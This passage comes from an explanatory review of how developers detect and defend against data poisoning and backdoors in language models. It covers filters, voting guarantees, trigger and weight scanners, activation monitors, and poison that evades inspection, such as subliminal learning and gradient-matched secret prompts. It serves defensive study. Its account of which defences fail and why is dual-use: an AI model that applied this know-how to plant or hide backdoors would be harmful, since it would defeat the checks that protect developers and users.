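Whether the shift is large enough to detect depends on the share of poison. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned and clean averages are a distance d apart, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in its direction. If the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction and d is 5, then 10% poison, a typical share of a single class in the image attacks, adds 2.25 and stands out. One poisoned sample in a million adds 0.000025, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between samples. The method therefore suits labelled datasets with a lot of poison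 in one class, but not web text for pretraining, which has no classes.

Simple filters can work well on fine-tuning data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested one filter that flags samples with unusually frequent words and another that asks a language model to review the data. Both caught every poisoned sample in a known backdoor attack with an odd trigger word. The word filter raised no false alarms on that dataset, while the language model wrongly flagged 6% of the clean samples. On a separate, clean dataset, the word filter flagged 3.6% of samples and the language model flagged 7.8%. In a set of 52,000 instructions, 7.8% is about 4,100 harmless examples, which a developer could probably replace.

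The same filters depend on the developer knowing what to look for. In another published attack, the poison was ordinary-looking text about Israeli dishes. The word filter caught none of this text, even after the researchers tuned the filter to the attack. The language model caught all of it, but the researchers had given the model a full description of the attack, which a real developer would seldom have.

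Developers of pretraining datasets already run quality filters for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, such filters removed some of the poison but did not distinguish it from ordinary comments.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, prevents an attacker from gaining influence by publishing one document many times. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues note in *Winter Soldier* (2025) that it can also defeat poisoning methods that rely on a model memorising particular passages. It would have done little against the 250 gibberish documents, because each contained its own random tokens and they shared only a short trigger.

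Provenance records list where each document came from and when the developer collected it. Combined with the hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended, they can also show whether a file has changed since. If a developer finds one poisoned document, they can use the records to remove everything else from the same source. Hu and colleagues advise developers to prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight, though they did not test how much this would help. A generally reliable source can still contain an outsider's comment or edit, and excluding all anonymous text would remove much of the web from the training data.

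### Why rare poison is hard to filter

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset had 260 billion tokens. If we assume for simplicity that its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, it had 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter that flagged 99% of poisoned documents and 1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 10,500 would be poisoned. Checking every flagged document for one minute would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work.

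However, the developer could discard all 2.6 million without checking them. This would remove 1% of the data, far less than ordinary quality filters do. The filter also would not need to catch nearly every poisoned document. Catching 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which failed to plant the gibberish backdoor at any model size in the experiments.

An attacker can respond by planting more. If N poisoned documents reach a filter that catches a share c of them, then

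N × (1 − c)

remain. An attacker who expects a 99% catch rate would plant 25,000 documents so that 250 got through, and the developer would then need to catch 99.6% to leave only 100. But the attacker's job has also become a hundred times larger. At the rates Graf and colleagues measured, getting 25,000 comments into a corpus would take about 630,000 comments on suitable pages instead of 6,300. A filter that an attacker can overwhelm in principle may still make the attack impractical.

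Hu and colleagues argue that filters must catch almost all the poisoned documents. That seems too pessimistic for one of their backdoors. The rare-character trigger almost stopped working in their largest model when they used a tenth as much poison, so a filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents might have had a similar effect.

Their other objection is more serious, because the most effective poison in their study was ordinary prose in varied styles, and one of the triggers was a plausible file path. A filter for strange characters or imitated conversations would catch neither. The 99% in the calculation above is an assumption, and a catch rate measured on gibberish would be a poor guide to the same filter's performance on documents like these.

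### Voting among models trained on separate data

Some training methods limit the damage from poisoned samples without identifying them. In one such method, the developer uses a hash function to assign each sample to one of k groups, trains a classifier on each group and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves how much poison this method can withstand. Wang and colleagues also discuss voting with their lethal dose conjecture.

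A sample's group depends only on the sample itself, so adding a poisoned one can't move any of the others. It changes one group and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer is certain to stay the same for up to

ρ = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

added samples, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers classify a picture of a road sign, and 700 vote for "stop", 250 for "speed limit" and 50 for other signs. A poisoned sample can at most change one "stop" vote to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 450 votes by two. After 225 poisoned samples, the two classes could be tied at 475. The answer is therefore safe against 224 poisoned samples, or 225 if the tie-breaking rule favours "stop". Altering an existing image counts as removing one sample and adding another, so the guarantee covers only half as many altered images.

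The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this guarantee. If the 1,000 classifiers' training data already contained up to 224 poisoned samples, the vote would have produced the same answer without those samples. That answer could still be wrong, because classifiers trained on clean data also make mistakes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

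Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table shows how many training images an attacker can add or remove while at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed tolerance |
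|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The guarantee covers at most half as many poisoned samples as there are classifiers, so a developer who wants more protection has to divide the data into more groups. With 1,000 groups, each CIFAR-10 classifier learns from about 50 images, or five per class. The vote is then right less than half the time, so more than half of the test images have no guarantee.

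Even the best guarantee for CIFAR-10 is only nine images, or 0.018% of the dataset, while Geiping and colleagues' attack altered 500. The guarantee is a minimum, and an attacker might need many more than nine, but nobody can guarantee that.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because each classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels before it uses the labels in its own group. With 1,000 classifiers, this version kept 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. It offers no such guarantee against outsiders who publish their own images.

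*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by using each sample to train several classifiers. If the lethal dose conjecture is true, there may be little room for a fundamentally better method.

This protection would be impractical for a large language model. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore about 500 models even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves 520 million each, the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model with 26 million parameters. Training 500 models of that size would take little computation, but they would be far less capable than one model with 13 billion parameters. Training 500 models with 13 billion parameters, each on its own 260 billion tokens, would take 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computation of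 training one.

Voting also works better for classification than for text generation. Classifiers can easily agree because they choose from a short list of labels, but even good language models rarely write the same sentence. The models could vote on one token at a time, but several next words are often acceptable, so the votes would split and the guarantee would weaken.

### Searching a finished model

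Developers can also test the model itself for poisoning. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarise documents, describes checking individual samples as infeasible when a model has trained on millions of them. It instead proposes making small changes to a document's opening sentences, which harm a poisoned model's summaries more than a clean model's.

A common approach to backdoors is to search for the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a search for a phrase that makes a model give the same suspicious output to many harmless prompts. The model's suspicion score is the share of prompts on which the phrase works. The researchers tested this on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors.

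Backdoors are presumably much rarer among the models people download, so false alarms matter more. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 clean models for every poisoned one.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Matsuoka, the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training, and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each new token.

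The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote varied insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. Matsuoka adds that the method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

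Other methods examine a model's parameters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the parameters of fine-tuned models, without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The test used only two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When the attacker trained models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although individual parts of the model still revealed it. An attacker who can only plant web pages could not add such a penalty, because they do not control the training method.

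*Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning. The largest differences in the parameters point to behaviour the model has just learned, and a monitor then checks whether a new prompt activates it. On 11 backdoored models, the monitor flagged every prompt with the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. An older method, BEAT, caught at most 21% of the triggered prompts in the same models when set to a 2% false-alarm rate. *Watch the Weights* requires a clean earlier version of the model, which a developer would not have if they had unknowingly poisoned the model during pretraining.

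If a developer monitors every prompt, even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector for models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Set to allow 5% false alarms, the detector flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of ordinary prompts in clean models. A service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would get 52,000 to 76,000 false alarms at those rates, and 5,000 at a rate of 0.5%.

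Matsuoka also describes detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when a backdoor is about to act. In controlled tests on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, the detectors achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful case had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC does not give the false-alarm rate at any particular detection threshold. The detectors worked without knowledge of the trigger, but Matsuoka warns that they might fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to avoid them.

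### Further training and checks on actions

The simplest repair is to train the model further on clean data, but the results are uneven. This slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor but hardly affected the path trigger in Hu and colleagues' largest model. A developer also can't easily tell when to stop, because a working backdoor doesn't show in the model's behaviour until someone supplies the trigger.

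Latent adversarial training aims more directly at hidden behaviour. The developer changes the model's internal activity until bad behaviour appears, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. The developer therefore doesn't have to search for harmful prompts or guess the trigger. According to Matsuoka, a targeted form of this method improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested.

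Hu and colleagues think monitoring an agent's actions is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Their backdoor could harm a user only if the computer ran the attacker's command. A developer can isolate the agent from important files, restrict it to a list of approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These controls do not depend on the trigger or on how the backdoor entered the model, but the study did not measure how often they would stop the attack. They would probably stop a download from an unknown address more reliably than a subtle flaw in otherwise useful code, and they would not stop a chatbot from giving false medical advice.

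### Poison that inspection can miss

Bouaziz and colleagues taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training text. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. Their result is also a problem for most data filters, which depend on the harmful behaviour, or at least the trigger, appearing somewhere in the training data.

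Their method applies the gradient matching of Witches' Brew to text. Using a model they had trained themselves, the researchers searched for token sequences that would change the parameters in much the same way as the secret prompt and response. In tests on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, these sequences made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

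The main measure of success was whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about one chance in 2,500 of being on that list, so several matches are strong evidence that the model trained on the data. But a token can be on the list without the model ever outputting it, so this standard is much easier to meet than reliably producing a harmful answer.

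The method also has requirements that most outsiders could not meet. The attacker has to know the model's architecture and the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and needs enough computing power to train a language model. Bouaziz and colleagues found that the poison worked across models of different sizes, but did not test other tokenizers. They used secret prompts of 256 random tokens and did not test whether the effect survived later training.

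The poisoned samples were easy to find. They read like jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated them all low quality. The researchers also suggest a perplexity filter, but the average perplexity they report, 8.6, would be normal for fluent text unless it is a logarithm. They acknowledge that later versions of the poison might be harder to detect. If so, searching the data for a known trigger would find nothing, and a scanner that looks for triggers among memorised examples would probably fail too.

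In subliminal learning, the training data look harmless even to someone who knows what the model will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, although the data never mentioned them.

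This effect requires a student that learns from another model's output, and usually one built on the same base model as the teacher. Draganov and colleagues cite tests in which the effect almost disappeared when researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen on data from GPT-4o. Researchers have found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in one Qwen and one Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA. That explanation is harder to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

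Draganov and colleagues found a related attack on fine-tuning data that worked across model families. None of the 11 data filters and other data-level defences they tested stopped it consistently. Their main filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. Filtering with spectral signatures also left the attack's success rates high.

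The attack requires far more access than planting a few web pages does. By default, every fine-tuning example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 among 10,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results, and it means clean data can dilute this kind of poison. A company that buys a whole dataset from one supplier would be more exposed than one that combines several sources.

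Tests of the finished models caught some of what the filters missed. When the researchers asked simple questions about the models' preferences, a second model flagged a problem in every test of the basic attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. The researchers did not formally test whether people reading the poisoned data would notice a pattern that the filters missed.
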